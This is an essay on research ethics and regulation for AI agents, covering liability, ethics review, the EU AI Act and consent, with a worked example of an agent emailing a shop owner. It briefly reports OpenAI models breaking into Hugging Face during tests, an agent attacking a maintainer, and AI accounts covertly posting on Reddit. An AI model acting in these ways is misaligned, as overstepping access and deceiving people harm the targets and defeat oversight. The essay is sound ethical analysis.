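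Liability for agents is also less settled than liability for most products. An agent may combine one company's model, another's software and a customer's instructions, and Staufer and colleagues warn that no single party is clearly responsible in such a chain. Wagman (2026) distinguishes between authorizing an agent to spend and authorizing it to judge in *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?* A customer who approves each purchase with a fingerprint has done some of the judging. If the customer sets a monthly limit and the agent chooses what to buy, it is harder to say whose mistake a bad order was.

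Supporters of review can argue that liability is weak, but that argument applies more to hobbyists than to universities. University researchers sign their papers, and their institutions usually have money, so they are among the easiest operators to hold liable for a serious harm. Prior review would add most where the harm is small and spread over many people, or can't be reversed.

### Hobbyist agents

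Liability often fails when a hobbyist is anonymous. The target of an attack like MJ Rathbun's may not know whom to sue, and even if they find out, the operator may have little money. Prior review wouldn't solve this, since an operator who hides from lawsuits can also fail to apply for approval. Neither liability nor review can reach an anonymous operator unless someone else controls something the agent needs.

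Someone can usually stop a hobbyist's agent. A hobbyist who pays for access to a commercial model has an account with its developer, who can suspend the account for breaking the usage policy and may hold payment details that a court could demand. The same is true of email services, code-hosting sites and companies that rent out servers. These companies can close the agent's account without knowing the operator's name. A website owner can also block the agent, and a volunteer maintainer can refuse its code.

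These checks mostly apply after someone complains, and they depend on the company's willingness to investigate. They also work better on some agents than others. An agent that spends money by card leaves records tied to a cardholder, while one that only sends email may leave little more than an address that the operator can replace in minutes. A hobbyist who runs a downloadable model on a home computer doesn't need an account with a model developer. If that agent also uses software designed to pass for a human visitor, websites are less able to keep it out.

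The AI Agent Index covers well-known products that people can use with little setup, so it leaves out agents that individuals build at home. Nobody has a comparable record of what hobbyists test before they connect an agent to the internet, and most of them presumably have no procedure that could be recorded this way.

### Research agents

Much research doesn't get ethics review either. The Common Rule usually doesn't cover studies that companies and nonprofits fund themselves. This matters more for AI than for most sciences because companies do so much of the research. AI Village belongs to a nonprofit, and OpenAI was running internal tests when its models broke into Hugging Face.

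University studies can also go without ethics review, because it is unclear whether the strangers an agent deals with count as human subjects. If a team tests whether an agent can complete a purchase, a review board may never consider the risks to the merchant.

*The ethical ambiguity of AI data enrichment* (2023) notes that it is often unclear whether even crowdworkers, whom researchers pay online to label data or write examples, meet the American definition of a human subject. A shop assistant who answers an agent's email has a weaker claim to meet it, because the researchers neither recruited nor paid them.

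*Human Participants in AI Research* (McKee, 2023) is the largest survey of what AI researchers report about ethics review. It used a language model to read every paper from two major conferences, NeurIPS in 2021 and 2022 and AAAI from 2021 to 2023. About 9% of the papers included original data collected from people. The model checked whether each of these reported an independent ethics review, consent and payment.

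| What the paper reported | NeurIPS | AAAI | Both, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent ethics review | 53.6% | 9.9% | 25.8% |
| Consent | 43.8% | 2.6% | 17.5% |
| Payment | 33.6% | 19.5% | 24.6% |

These figures count only what papers reported. Some teams probably had approval and didn't mention it, and others may have had no duty to seek it, so the figures don't show that three-quarters of the studies broke a rule. McKee also calls the assessment exploratory because a language model read the papers. But the difference between the two conferences is too large to be explained by a few misread papers. It may reflect what the conferences ask for as much as what researchers do.

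Older counts show the same pattern. *Use of Formal Ethical Reviews in NLP Literature* (2021) found that about 35% of papers at CHI, a conference on how people use computers, mentioned an IRB or similar review, compared with fewer than 2.5% at CVPR, a computer vision conference. CHI papers involve people far more often, which explains much of the gap. *Surveys Considered Harmful?* (2024), a smaller study, avoids this problem by looking only at AI research papers that surveyed people. It found 20 that mentioned neither ethics approval nor informed consent.

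There seems to be no newer count across whole conferences, and no count at all for studies of agents with real-world access. Conferences now ask about ethics review. The NeurIPS checklist, as reproduced in *When Empathy Misses the Goal* (2026), asks whether a paper describes the risks to participants and whether the researchers obtained approval from an IRB or its equivalent. That team answered yes because a departmental ethics committee at Ben-Gurion University had approved its study. But under the guidelines, approval only "may be required", depending on the country. Researchers can also answer "not applicable" if a paper involves neither crowdsourcing nor human subjects, and a team whose agent emailed strangers could give that answer in good faith.

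Ethics review therefore covers university studies that recruit people and record what they do, but it often doesn't cover the studies that the proposal is about, in which an agent affects people whom nobody recruited. The charge of inconsistency still applies, because the proposal would create the unequal treatment that the objection describes. But that unequal treatment is largely hypothetical at present, so people who complain that agent researchers already face a much heavier burden than companies are often mistaken.

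### The European Union's AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, places duties on products but broadly exempts research. The text now in force includes amendments from July 2026, marked up in the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Article 2(6) exempts AI systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development on a system before it reaches the market or goes into service, except for testing in real-world conditions.

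Many agent studies fit the first exemption poorly. Kapoor and colleagues used a commercial model and a public agent framework, neither of which was built solely for research. A study like theirs may therefore fall under the Act, but the researchers would have few duties because the Act's heaviest requirements apply to "high-risk" systems.

For those systems the Act does require prior review of real-world tests, even when a company runs them. Under Articles 60 and 61, a company that wants to test a high-risk system on people before launch must meet conditions that include the following:

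- It files a testing plan with the national market surveillance authority, the body that polices product rules. If the authority doesn't answer within 30 days, the plan counts as approved, unless national law rules out approval by silence.
- It obtains informed consent from the subjects beforehand, after explaining the test's purpose, conditions and expected length. Subjects may withdraw at any time without giving a reason and ask the company to delete their data. There is a limited exception for law enforcement.
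- It ends the test within six months, or within twelve if it notifies the authority and explains why it needs longer.
- Qualified people oversee the test, and it must be possible to reverse or disregard the system's decisions.
- It reports serious incidents and is liable under existing law for any damage.

Article 60 of the EU AI Act subjects companies' real-world tests of high-risk AI systems to prior review and later liability. Article 60(3) also leaves in place any ethics review that other laws require. However, the approving body is a product regulator, and it can approve a plan without ever replying, which an institutional review board can't do.

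Ordinary shopping and messaging agents fall outside these testing rules. The Act's Annex III lists the main high-risk uses, including hiring, education, credit scoring, policing and critical infrastructure. The list covers an agent that screens job applicants but not one that buys groceries or emails charities. Safety components of regulated products can also count as high-risk, but a new paragraph excludes systems used only for purposes such as convenience or user assistance, unless their failure would endanger health or safety, according to the official text in Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

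Two of the Act's definitions, reprinted in Future of Life Institute's *Article 60*, limit the testing rules further. Real-world testing means a temporary test of a system for its intended purpose, partly to check that it meets the Act's requirements. This does not cover a project that gives agents open-ended goals to see what happens. A "subject" is a person who participates in the test. Someone who only receives an email from the system may not be a participant, so the Act leaves much the same doubt about third parties as the Common Rule does.

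Messaging agents have a lighter duty. Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design systems that deal directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with an AI, unless it is obvious. Article 2(10) frees hobbyists from the Act's obligations on users when their activity is purely personal and non-professional. Article 2(12) exempts free and open-source systems unless they are high-risk or fall under the Act's prohibitions or Article 50.

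Many of the product rules haven't taken effect yet. The July amendments postponed the requirements for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for systems covered by product safety law. The postponement doesn't cover Article 60, the article on testing, but does cover the rules that classify systems as high-risk, so it is unclear how much effect Article 60 can have before then. In the United States, state laws on frontier AI, such as California's SB 53, place duties on large developers and don't regulate each use of an agent.

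Once the high-risk rules apply, a company launching a system will have to meet requirements for things such as data quality and documentation. But the consent rule in Article 61 covers only tests before launch. A company testing a hiring system needs consent from the applicants in the trial, but the Act doesn't require it from applicants assessed with the finished product.

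## Is research different enough to justify a stricter rule?

A scientist who wants to interview people for a study often needs a committee's approval, while a journalist can ask the same people the same questions without it. Mollen uses this contrast to introduce the problem of what, if anything, justifies stricter ethical demands on an activity when it is part of research. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson calls this the boundary problem of research ethics, and he found similar overlaps in fishing, traffic, sports and business.

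The main premise of the consistency version of the objection is that research differs morally from other activities only in its risk, if at all. If that premise is false, a university may owe a stranger more than a company does, even when their agents are identical.

Doctors have had the same argument about their own work. Harris and Naylor (2014), in *Double standards in clinical practice ethics*, pointed out that clinical research needs a committee's approval and clinical practice doesn't, although practice can also carry considerable risk. Professor Gruen, quoted in MJA InSight (2014), called the comparison unfair because the goals and vulnerabilities are different, and added that oversight is much easier to enforce in research. That is a practical reason to start with universities, which already have committees and can discipline their staff. But it doesn't show that researchers owe people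 more than companies do, and a company with a registered address is also easy to reach.

### One email from three senders

Suppose an agent emails Marta, who owns a bicycle repair shop. The email discloses that the sender is an AI, says the opening hours on her website don't match those on an online map, and offers to correct and tidy the site for $40. The hours do match, but the agent misread a page. Marta spends ten minutes checking and then deletes the email.

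There are three possible senders, and all of them use the same model, software and wording:

- A university team is studying whether agents can find paying clients, and plans to publish the results.
- A web designer pays a company for the agent because she wants more clients.
- A hobbyist runs the agent at home to see whether it can earn back its running costs, and doesn't plan to report anything.

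In all three cases the agent would do the work if Marta paid. Each sender takes the same ten minutes of her time, and she cannot tell from the email which of them sent it. So if the university's email needs stricter treatment, the reason must be something other than its immediate effect on her.

### Reasons that don't single out research

In *Research Exceptionalism*, Wilson and Hunter (2010) defend special treatment for research but reject the usual reasons for it. Special treatment needs a defence partly because it is expensive. They cite an estimate that a British committee spent £800 considering an application and the researcher spent £850 preparing it. The health service's form ran to 34 pages.

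An activity can be risky enough to need regulation without needing ethics review. Risk is a common reason given for reviewing research, but many other risky activities never go before a committee. Wilson and Hunter, for example, think driving should be regulated fairly strictly but see no need for driving ethics committees.

Another argument for a stricter rule is the history of abuse in research. London (2022), in *For the Common Good*, recounts how American researchers relied on people who could hardly refuse. In 1972, officials at the US Food and Drug Administration estimated that more than 90% of investigational drugs were given to prisoners first. In the forty-year Tuskegee study, government researchers deceived men with syphilis to observe the disease. In a passage that Mollen quotes, Wilson and Hunter accept that such cases show how people can abuse unregulated research, but deny that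 they show regulation would prevent the abuse.

The aim of gaining knowledge doesn't make research especially suspect either. Wilson and Hunter accept that some knowledge is wrong to pursue, such as a science of torture, but very little of what committees examine is like that. They also note that television producers restage Stanley Milgram's experiments on obedience to authority without asking a committee, although a committee today would probably reject them as research. If the experiments are objectionable because of what they do to participants, they should be just as objectionable on television.

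Sachs (2010), in *The exceptional ethics of the investigator-subject relationship*, takes the charge of inconsistency further by questioning six rules that committees enforce. Researchers must design scientifically valid studies, minimize risks, and give subjects access to effective treatments afterwards. They may not pay subjects to take risks or pay them too much, and they must let subjects withdraw unconditionally. Sachs argues that we would never consider imposing the same rules on employers or on people who organize volunteers, although those relationships seem to be like the one between researcher and subject in every ethically relevant way. He concludes that we should re-examine the rules.

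Most of these rules don't fit Marta's case, because nobody enrolled her, paid her or gave her a treatment. The rule about minimizing risk does, but it applies equally to all three senders, since each could have made the agent check the opening hours twice. The rule about valid design seems more specific to research, because if the university's study is too badly designed to answer its question, Marta loses ten minutes for nothing. But a hopeless sales campaign also wastes her time, and nobody checks beforehand whether the designer's emails have a reasonable chance of selling anything.

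Wilson and Hunter give three reasons for treating research as special: it typically puts risk on people who don't benefit from it, it depends on public trust, and its moral choices are complex enough to suit a committee. John (2010) answered them in *Three Worries About Three Arguments for Research Exceptionalism*. Marta's email is a useful test of these reasons because each can justify a stricter rule for research agents only if it distinguishes the university from the other two senders.

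### Risk for other people's benefit

*Requirements for ethics committee review for studies submitted to Implementation Science* argues that people take risks at work, at the doctor's and in cars, but that in research they take them largely for the benefit of others.

The distinction between research and ordinary practice works well for patients. A doctor who orders a blood test to make a diagnosis exposes the patient to a small risk for the patient's own benefit. If a researcher orders an extra blood test to collect data, the patient takes the same risk for the benefit of future patients, so the researcher needs a justification that the doctor doesn't.

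This argument fits Marta's case poorly, because all three senders use her time for someone else's benefit. The university team wants a publication, the designer wants income and the hobbyist wants the agent to be worth what it costs to run. If taking a stranger's time for one's own ends requires committee review, the sales agent needs it as much as the research agent does. The argument compares research subjects with patients, workers and drivers, who mostly gain from the risks they take. Third parties can bear risk without gaining anything, as a pedestrian does when a stranger drives to the shops.

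A defender of the distinction might answer that sales emails benefit the recipients who want what the seller offers. Suppose one recipient in 50 pays the $40 for work worth $100 to them, and the other 49 each lose ten minutes. The buyer gains $60. The others lose just over eight hours in total, worth about $163 at $20 an hour, so the recipients as a group lose about $100. They might gain overall if the offer were better or the email shorter. Either way, the result is the same for all three senders because they make the same offer.

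The result would change if the university's offer were false. A team that only wanted to count replies might not intend to fix anyone's website, so even interested recipients would gain nothing. Some studies do impose risk without benefit in this way, and honest selling doesn't. But a fraudster who takes the $40 and disappears is even worse. The difference is between genuine and false offers, and researchers and sellers can make either kind.

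Another possible answer is that Marta takes part in commerce herself and may advertise to strangers, so it is fair for strangers to advertise to her. This is a reasonable defence of the designer, at least when the volume of email is low. But Marta also benefits from research, which has given her safer brakes and better medicine, so by the same reasoning she could owe researchers a little of her time. It is not obvious that either the designer or a researcher has a better claim to ten minutes of it.

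### The value of the findings

Unlike the other two, the university's email produces findings that other people can use. If the team finds that the agent misreads opening hours in one email out of ten, the developer can fix the problem and shop owners can learn to be suspicious. The designer's agent may make the same mistake a thousand times without anyone keeping track.

This value counts in favour of the study, and a review board would weigh it against the risks. The research email is therefore the easiest of the three to justify if we judge by who gains from Marta's ten minutes. Hansson goes further in *Reversing "Research Exceptionalism"*, his 2010 reply to Wilson and Hunter. He thinks the case for stricter rules on research is weak, and that there is a better case for stricter rules outside research. If people are going to do something risky anyway, he argues, it is usually better that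 they do it as research, because then somebody evaluates it and others can learn from the results. He wants to keep research ethics strict and use it as a model for stricter rules elsewhere.

The history that London describes complicates this defence, because researchers have repeatedly used the value of their findings to excuse what they did to people. In 1967 Walsh McDermott, a prominent American doctor, thought it unavoidable that some "already unlucky individuals" would have to suffer for medical progress. In 1969 a scientific committee reviewed the Tuskegee study and voted to let it continue, although an official panel later judged the study scientifically unsound, with meagre results compared with the known risks. These researchers could sincerely believe they were serving the public, which made them poor judges of whether the sacrifice was worthwhile.

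The value of a study's findings is a reason to let it impose more risk. Who should decide whether the findings are valuable enough is a separate question, and the record is a reason not to leave that to the researchers. The designer is biased too, but she doesn't usually justify her emails by claiming that they serve the public.

The argument for outside review applies only if the university team wants an allowance that the designer wouldn't get, such as sending more emails than a mail provider's rules permit or leaving a known error uncorrected to measure its effect. Someone independent should then check that the knowledge gained justifies the allowance.

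### Public trust as a shared resource

London explains in detail why research depends on trust. He thinks review assures the public that research is voluntary cooperation in which nobody exploits the people who take part. He rejects the paternalistic idea that committees exist to protect people who can't judge risks for themselves. He compares public trust to a common pasture, where each herder gains by adding another animal but everyone bears the damage to the grass, and eventually the pasture is ruined.

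To illustrate the incentive with invented numbers, suppose a research team saves $5,000 by cutting a corner, and this costs the field an average of $100,000 in lost cooperation, shared equally among 1,000 teams. Each team loses $100, so the one that cut the corner is still $4,900 ahead. But if all 1,000 teams do the same, each saves $5,000 and loses $100,000, so they would all have been better off if something had stopped every team from cutting the corner.

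London thinks American medicine was close to this point in the 1960s. Henry Beecher, who exposed many abuses in 1966, looked at 100 studies from one year of a leading medical journal and found 12 that seemed unethical. Beecher hoped for more responsible researchers, but London puts more weight on the circumstances they worked in. Careful studies took longer and cost more, and universities promoted people for publishing.

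Review before a study starts also gives the public better information. Without it, outsiders see only the studies that go wrong, and they can't tell a careful team with bad luck from a reckless one. London gives the example of the 2006 trial of the drug TGN1412, in which six participants had life-threatening reactions to a dose the researchers had expected to be very low. The sociologist Robert Dingwall, a critic of the spread of ethics review, conceded that evidence that the trial had been properly reviewed had limited the damage to confidence in research.

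Marta's three senders do differ somewhat in how they affect her trust. If she learns that the false claim about her shop came from a university experiment, she may refuse to fill in another university's survey, even if no agent is involved. The designer's email is unlikely to have that effect, though it might put her off other web designers.

But the designer and the hobbyist use up a shared resource too. Each misleading email makes Marta less willing to read messages from strangers, which hurts honest sellers and researchers who write to her later. Whoever sends the most email does the most damage. Mollen similarly argues that companies that run experiments also need public trust in their researchers to succeed in the market, so it isn't clear why only scientists' trustworthiness should need safeguarding.

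Relying on public trust also rewards secrecy. Marta's email identifies the sender as an AI but doesn't mention a study, so her opinion of universities will change only if someone tells her about it. A team that never told her would do less damage to trust than one that did. London's version avoids this problem because he cares about whether trust is warranted, and trust that depends on people not knowing about a study is not. That standard is better, but it isn't specific to research, because Marta has just as much interest in whether the designer deserves her trust.

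### Does ethics review make people trust research?

Mollen points out that the argument from trust needs evidence that the higher demands on research affect public trust, and that it is unclear whether they do. The existing evidence is thin and comes mostly from health research.

Many people don't know that ethics committees exist. *Young people's views about the purpose and composition of research ethics committees* reports interviews with young people in Britain, three-quarters of whom had been part of a long-running health study since birth. Most knew little or nothing about ethics committees. In *Community Day at the IRB*, Luthardt, Evans and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University describe review boards as "largely mysterious" to people in many communities. They invited local residents to a half-day session with the university's board, hypothesizing that people who understood its work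 would feel more confident about taking part in research. A committee can't reassure people who have never heard of it, but it may still increase their trust in research by preventing scandals they would have heard about.

Explaining the safeguards may help. In *Let's get the best quality research we can*, most men in a set of focus groups were happy for researchers to review medical records without consent, and became more so once they understood the safeguards and the problem of selection bias. This is the most direct support for the trust argument here, but the men learned about both, so the safeguards may not fully explain the change. The discussions also concerned medical records and the National Health Service, which many British people already trust, whereas Marta has no such relationship with the university that emailed her.

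However, *Clinical research without consent in adults in the emergency setting* discusses surveys which suggest that people may accept experimental treatments more readily outside research than within it. If knowing that research has extra safeguards did much to reassure people, we would expect the opposite. But the people surveyed may have been reacting to the idea of being experimented on, and may not have known about the safeguards.

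Researchers are divided on the effects of ethics review. In *Perspectives of Singaporean biomedical researchers and research support staff*, most respondents thought that review had a positive effect overall, but a sizeable proportion saw no effect on some matters, including public trust. Their opinion of what the public thinks is weaker evidence than asking the public.

Approval is not enough to keep public trust. In *The social licence for data-intensive health research*, Muller, Kalkman and colleagues (2021) conclude from scandals over the sharing of medical data that researchers may have to go beyond what the law requires. The study that posted AI-generated messages on Reddit caused an outcry even though the University of Zurich had approved it. The TGN1412 drug trial suggests that approval can be enough, but it is a single case, and we cannot know how the public would have reacted to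 the same accident without prior approval.

This evidence makes it plausible that people accept research more readily when they understand how it is supervised. It doesn't show that requiring approval for every agent study would raise trust enough to justify the requirement. Researchers could test this fairly easily by sending two versions of an invitation, one mentioning a committee's approval, and comparing how many people agree to take part.

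### Choices that suit a committee

Wilson and Hunter's remaining reason is that research raises moral questions too complex for a fixed rule. They describe professional codes of ethics as blunt tools that need interpreting, and they think a committee is likely to interpret them more reliably than one person. They cite the range of experience on a committee and the Condorcet jury theorem, a result about majority voting. If five people judge independently and each has a 70% chance of being right, the majority will be right about 84% of the time. But if each has only a 40% chance, the majority will be right about 32% of the time, which is worse than one member alone.

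The theorem therefore helps only if committee members are better than chance and don't all make the same mistake. That is a reasonable assumption when they judge, for example, whether a consent form is clear. It is less safe when they predict what an agent with an email account will do, because members with no experience of agents may all miss the same thing. London also concedes that the public's representatives on committees often fail to act as a strong, independent check.

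Researchers might know more about the agent than the committee does, but Mollen cites Wilkinson, another commentator on Wilson and Hunter, to argue against leaving the decision to them. Researchers can usually foresee the implications of their work, but they have an incentive to judge it too favourably. London adds that a committee can improve even studies it barely examines, because researchers know that a rejected application means delay and so design the study more carefully before they submit it. Marta's university team might make the agent check its claims because it expected someone to ask.

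All of this could apply to the designer too. She has an incentive to judge her own emails favourably, and the prospect of a review would probably make her more careful. The case for a stricter rule for research therefore depends on whether the choices behind the university's email are harder than those behind hers.

For this email, research isn't different enough to justify a stricter rule. Four rules would cover most of what could go wrong: check factual claims, disclose that the sender is an AI, write only once, and accept a refusal. Anyone could follow them without asking a committee how they apply to each message. Uncertainty about the agent's behaviour isn't unique to the university either. Wilson and Hunter note that ignorance of the effects is a large part of what makes something research, but the hobbyist is probably just as ignorant. A company that has sent a million of these emails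 and tracked the complaints may know much more. This difference in knowledge depends more on experience with the agent than on the purpose of the email.

Other studies involve harder choices. A team may want to let an agent keep making a false claim to measure how many people believe it. It may want to write to people in debt because they are most likely to fall for a bad offer. Or it may want to test a model with its safeguards off, as AISI did. A designer who notices that her agent is insulting potential clients has good reason to stop it, but a researcher may have a reason to keep watching. This difference between research and most selling is the best argument for a committee. The argument applies to studies that need something to go wrong or that remove a safeguard, so it leaves out many studies of agents that shop or send ordinary emails.

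Wilson and Hunter leave open whether all research needs strict review or only certain kinds, such as clinical trials. One reason they suggest for including everything is that it may be hard to tell troubling studies from harmless ones without looking at them. For research on agents, a few questions might be enough to sort many of these studies, such as whether the team plans to deceive anyone or has disabled a safeguard. If so, it would be hard to justify £1,650 of paperwork on Marta's email.

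### Tests by universities and tests by companies

Some commentators thought Wilson and Hunter had put the boundary in the wrong place. Mollen cites Miller and Moffatt for the point that different kinds of research face different standards. The boundary therefore separates regulated research from other research, and Mollen asks whether anything justifies it. He defines regulated research as research under ethical rules that are mandatory, come from outside the organisation and can stop a study.

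Suppose the company that makes the designer's agent sends Marta the same email to find out whether a new version attracts more clients. The company is also doing research, but it pays for the work itself and no ethics committee reviews it. Mollen considers four differences that might justify treating the company more leniently than the university.

Mollen begins with risk and finds dangerous and harmless tests both inside and outside universities. One of Uber's experimental self-driving cars killed a pedestrian, and Amnesty International accused the Dutch police of violating human rights in experiments with predictive policing. These examples show that universities are not alone in running dangerous tests, but they are weaker evidence that the two groups are equally risky. If one company test in a hundred were dangerous and only one university test in ten thousand, both groups would have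 examples of dangerous tests, but there would still be a good reason to treat them differently. Mollen says he is denying only that there is an apparent difference in the potential for harm. That is enough for Marta's case, since the two emails are the same.

The setting doesn't separate the two tests either, since both take place outside a laboratory. Some scholars argue that researchers may observe public behaviour without consent. Mollen replies that this would justify adjusting what researchers have to do in public places, but not giving some people the protection of research ethics and denying it to others.

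He then rejects the general argument that research and commercial work should be treated differently because their goals differ. Companies sometimes study social problems, universities sometimes develop products, and people in both may simply be curious. He accepts that a specific goal could override a specific protection. For instance, the university might persuade a committee that its finding was important enough to justify an unannounced email, but the company should then have to make its case too.

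Mollen can't fully dismiss one difference, the researcher's professional role. Doctors and lawyers have special duties because of their professions, and perhaps university scientists do too. Public funding might justify such duties, but Mollen points out that police forces also spend public money on experiments without facing research ethics rules, and that companies rely on public roads and other facilities. He also dislikes the idea that a profession has strict duties only because it came to see itself as having them. Regulators would then place the heaviest demands on the people most willing to accept them, and everyone else could avoid them by saying such duties aren't part of the job.

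Even so, he calls this part of his argument "somewhat inconclusive". He accepts that different professional settings may give different reasons for overriding a duty, and suggests that further work should base researchers' obligations first on their work as researchers and then on who employs them. He therefore rests his case for equal treatment partly on the danger of regulatory arbitrage.

A special role could give the university team special duties without requiring a committee to approve its work in advance. Lawyers have strict duties to their clients, but no independent body approves each case before they take it. A scientist might likewise owe Marta an honest email and a correction, and answer to an employer or a professional body for failing to provide them. A defender of prior review needs a reason beyond the stricter duty, such as harm that nobody can repair afterwards or a choice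 too difficult to leave to the team.

Mollen's suggestion would give the university and the company the same obligations, because both emailed Marta to learn something. It gives less guidance about the other two senders. The hobbyist wants to learn whether the agent can pay for itself, which might be enough to count as research if the obligations come from the activity. The designer wants only a client, so she would have no research obligations, although her agent made the same false claim.

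## Does missing consent set an experiment apart from a product?

Marta never agreed to take part in the university's study, but she never agreed to hear from the web designer's agent or the hobbyist's either. Missing consent can justify a stricter rule for research only if it is worse to study people without asking than to sell to them without asking.

### Users, participants and third parties

The designer is the agent's user. She chose the product, accepted the company's terms and can cancel when she likes. Few people read such terms closely, so her acceptance is weak evidence that she understood them, but she knows she is using an agent and she benefits from it.

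A recruited participant agrees to something more specific. Trott's *Informed consent is central to research ethics* describes the conditions set by the Belmont Report, an American statement of principles from 1978. Researchers must give people the relevant information in a form they can understand, and must not put undue pressure on them. Someone recruited through Prolific can read what a study involves and turn it down.

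Neither the commercial agent nor the research agent has the consent of third parties like Marta. She has never seen the designer's contract with the agent company, and the university hasn't sent her a consent form. People sometimes contrast products, whose users have accepted the terms, with experiments on people who haven't agreed to anything, but that compares one agent's user with another agent's third party.

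Accepting a website's terms doesn't change this. In the Reddit experiment that the University of Zurich approved, AI accounts argued with people on ChangeMyView, a forum with about 3.8 million members. These people had accepted Reddit's terms but had no agreement with the researchers. The forum's rules also banned undisclosed AI content, and its moderators said afterwards that they would have refused permission. The researchers admitted breaking the rules but argued that the topic was important enough to justify it. The members have a stronger complaint than Marta, because their moderators had in effect already said no. They could make the same complaint about a company that broke the rule to advertise.

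### How a study uses Marta's answer

Unlike the designer, the university uses Marta's response as data. If she deletes the email, the designer gets nothing from her, but the university team still records that its agent failed to win a client. She therefore can't refuse to contribute to the study. This is probably the best reason to think that consent matters more in research.

But companies collect refusals too. The maker of the designer's agent may count ignored emails to learn which wording sells. Many companies run A/B tests, showing two versions of something to randomly chosen groups and comparing the results. *An Overview of Innovative Approaches to Support Timely and Agile Health Communication* notes that social media users don't consent to such tests and rarely know about them.

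How much this matters depends on what the sender records. A count of unanswered emails would reveal nothing about Marta, but a record of how easily she gave in to pressure would. The Zurich team came close to the second case by having a model infer people's personal characteristics from their posting history. The team also falsely told the model in its instructions that these people had given informed consent.

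Researchers may also publish the replies they get, which can make research worse for the recipient. Anything Pike wrote to AI Village's agent would probably have become public, whereas a company normally has no reason to publish a refusal. But a research team can treat publication separately from contact. By the time it wants to quote Marta, it has already corresponded with her, so it can ask her permission or leave out her name.

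People who run businesses also expect strangers to contact them about business. Online shop owners invite orders from anybody, so a research agent that orders a lamp and pays for it has done what they asked. But few of them expect an inquiry to be part of an experiment. *Public attitudes towards social media field experiments* (Straub, Burton and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 499 American social media users. About half thought that academics had sent users private messages as part of experiments, and two-thirds thought that academics had created fake accounts. Even those people may not expect a researcher to contact them this way.

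These expectations do little to justify what commercial agents do. Pike's address was in the record of a code change, which is hardly an invitation to send him offers. A retailer that blocks agents has withdrawn its invitation to research and commercial agents alike. And people may expect sales messages only because they have failed to stop them, so expecting the messages doesn't mean they welcome them.

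The difference in expectations does support a narrower duty to tell recipients that a message is part of a study. People also seem to care about this most. Straub and colleagues asked people how much each of nine features of a study affected their concern. Participants' awareness of the study ranked first, and 38.3% of respondents called it extremely important, compared with 21.2% for the type of data. People cared less about whether a researcher or an automated account delivered the message.

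### Waivers and debriefing

Ethics rules allow review boards to waive consent. Vogt, Heck and colleagues report in *Aversion to pragmatic randomised controlled trials* that boards customarily do so for low-risk hospital trials when asking for consent would make the trial impracticable. This can happen when asking would make the results a poor guide to ordinary practice, for example because only willing patients would take part.

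For agent studies, whether consent is practicable depends largely on what the team wants to measure. Warning shop owners would ruin a study of how many of them believe a false claim, but a team testing whether the agent can read opening hours correctly could ask 50 owners to volunteer. A board may decide, however, that the second study has no human subjects because the team is studying only the agent, in which case the researchers need neither consent nor a waiver. Researchers may therefore have to justify going without consent when it is hard to get, but not when it would have been easy.

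Asking for consent also takes up strangers' time. Suppose a team needs 100 recipients, one person in 20 agrees to take part, and the request takes three minutes to read. The team has to write to 2,000 people, who together spend 100 hours on the request. Sending the ten-minute email to 100 people without asking would have taken about 17 hours of their time. But consent matters for more than saving time, and the 100 people who agreed would have made a real choice. A compromise is to say in the first line that the message comes from a university study, so that Marta can stop reading there. This is weaker than consent and may change how she treats the agent, but it takes her only a few seconds.

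Deceiving people usually requires more than a waiver. According to Trott, boards typically allow it only when the study poses no physical or psychological risk, the research is valuable, and the researchers have a clear plan to debrief participants straight afterwards by telling them what really happened and why.

A debriefing would correct the false claim about Marta's opening hours and give her someone to complain to. The team could also let her withdraw her data. She would still have lost ten minutes, and agreeing afterwards isn't the same as having a chance to refuse. But the designer probably wouldn't offer even a debriefing, so a university that debriefs people treats them better in this respect than most sellers do. Many researchers may not debrief people, though. Straub and colleagues cite an estimate that fewer than 30% of papers mention any debriefing.

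Debriefing people can also hurt them. The Zurich team told the forum's moderators about the experiment once it was over, as its board had approved, and the moderators told the members. Trott thinks the experiment damaged members' trust that they were arguing with real people in good faith. They could hardly have lost that trust without hearing about the experiment, but leaving them deceived would have been worse.

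### The Facebook emotional contagion study

The best-known dispute about consent to online experiments concerns Facebook's News Feed, the page where users see their friends' posts. Friends usually post more than anyone can read, so an algorithm chooses what to show. *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (Kramer, Guillory and Hancock, 2014) used the feed to test whether emotions spread between people who aren't interacting directly.

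From 11 to 18 January 2012, Facebook altered the feeds of 689,003 people who used the site in English. Software classed a post as positive or negative if it contained at least one word of that kind. One group saw fewer positive posts and another saw fewer negative ones. Each time these users opened the feed, each post of the relevant kind had a 10% to 90% chance of being left out, depending on the user. Each of these groups had a separate control group, which lost a similar share of posts at random. Users could still find the missing posts on their friends' pages, and the experiment didn't affect private messages.

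The researchers then measured the emotional words in the users' own posts, which contained more than 122 million words. The changes below are percentage-point differences from the control groups.

| Posts that Facebook reduced | Positive words in users' own posts | Negative words in users' own posts |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | Down 0.1 | Up 0.04 |
| Negative | Up 0.06 | Down 0.07 |

The largest of these changes was one fewer positive word per thousand, or about a fiftieth of a standard deviation. Users who saw fewer positive posts also wrote about 3% fewer words. Such small averages suggest the typical user came to little harm. They are less reassuring about users who were already depressed, because an average can hide a larger effect on a few people, and the study counted words rather than asking users how they felt.

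Nobody asked the users about this particular experiment. Kramer and colleagues wrote that users gave informed consent by accepting Facebook's Data Use Policy, as everyone does before opening an account. That is hard to accept under the Belmont Report's conditions, because the general policy told users nothing about the study. Unlike Facebook's own users, Marta hasn't accepted any terms.

Kramer worked at Facebook, Hancock was at Cornell University, and Guillory was a graduate student there. All three designed the study, but only Kramer carried it out and analysed the data. Cornell's review board decided that the project didn't fall under the university's programme for protecting research subjects, because Facebook had conducted it for internal purposes. That decision left open whether it was acceptable to alter people's feeds without telling them.

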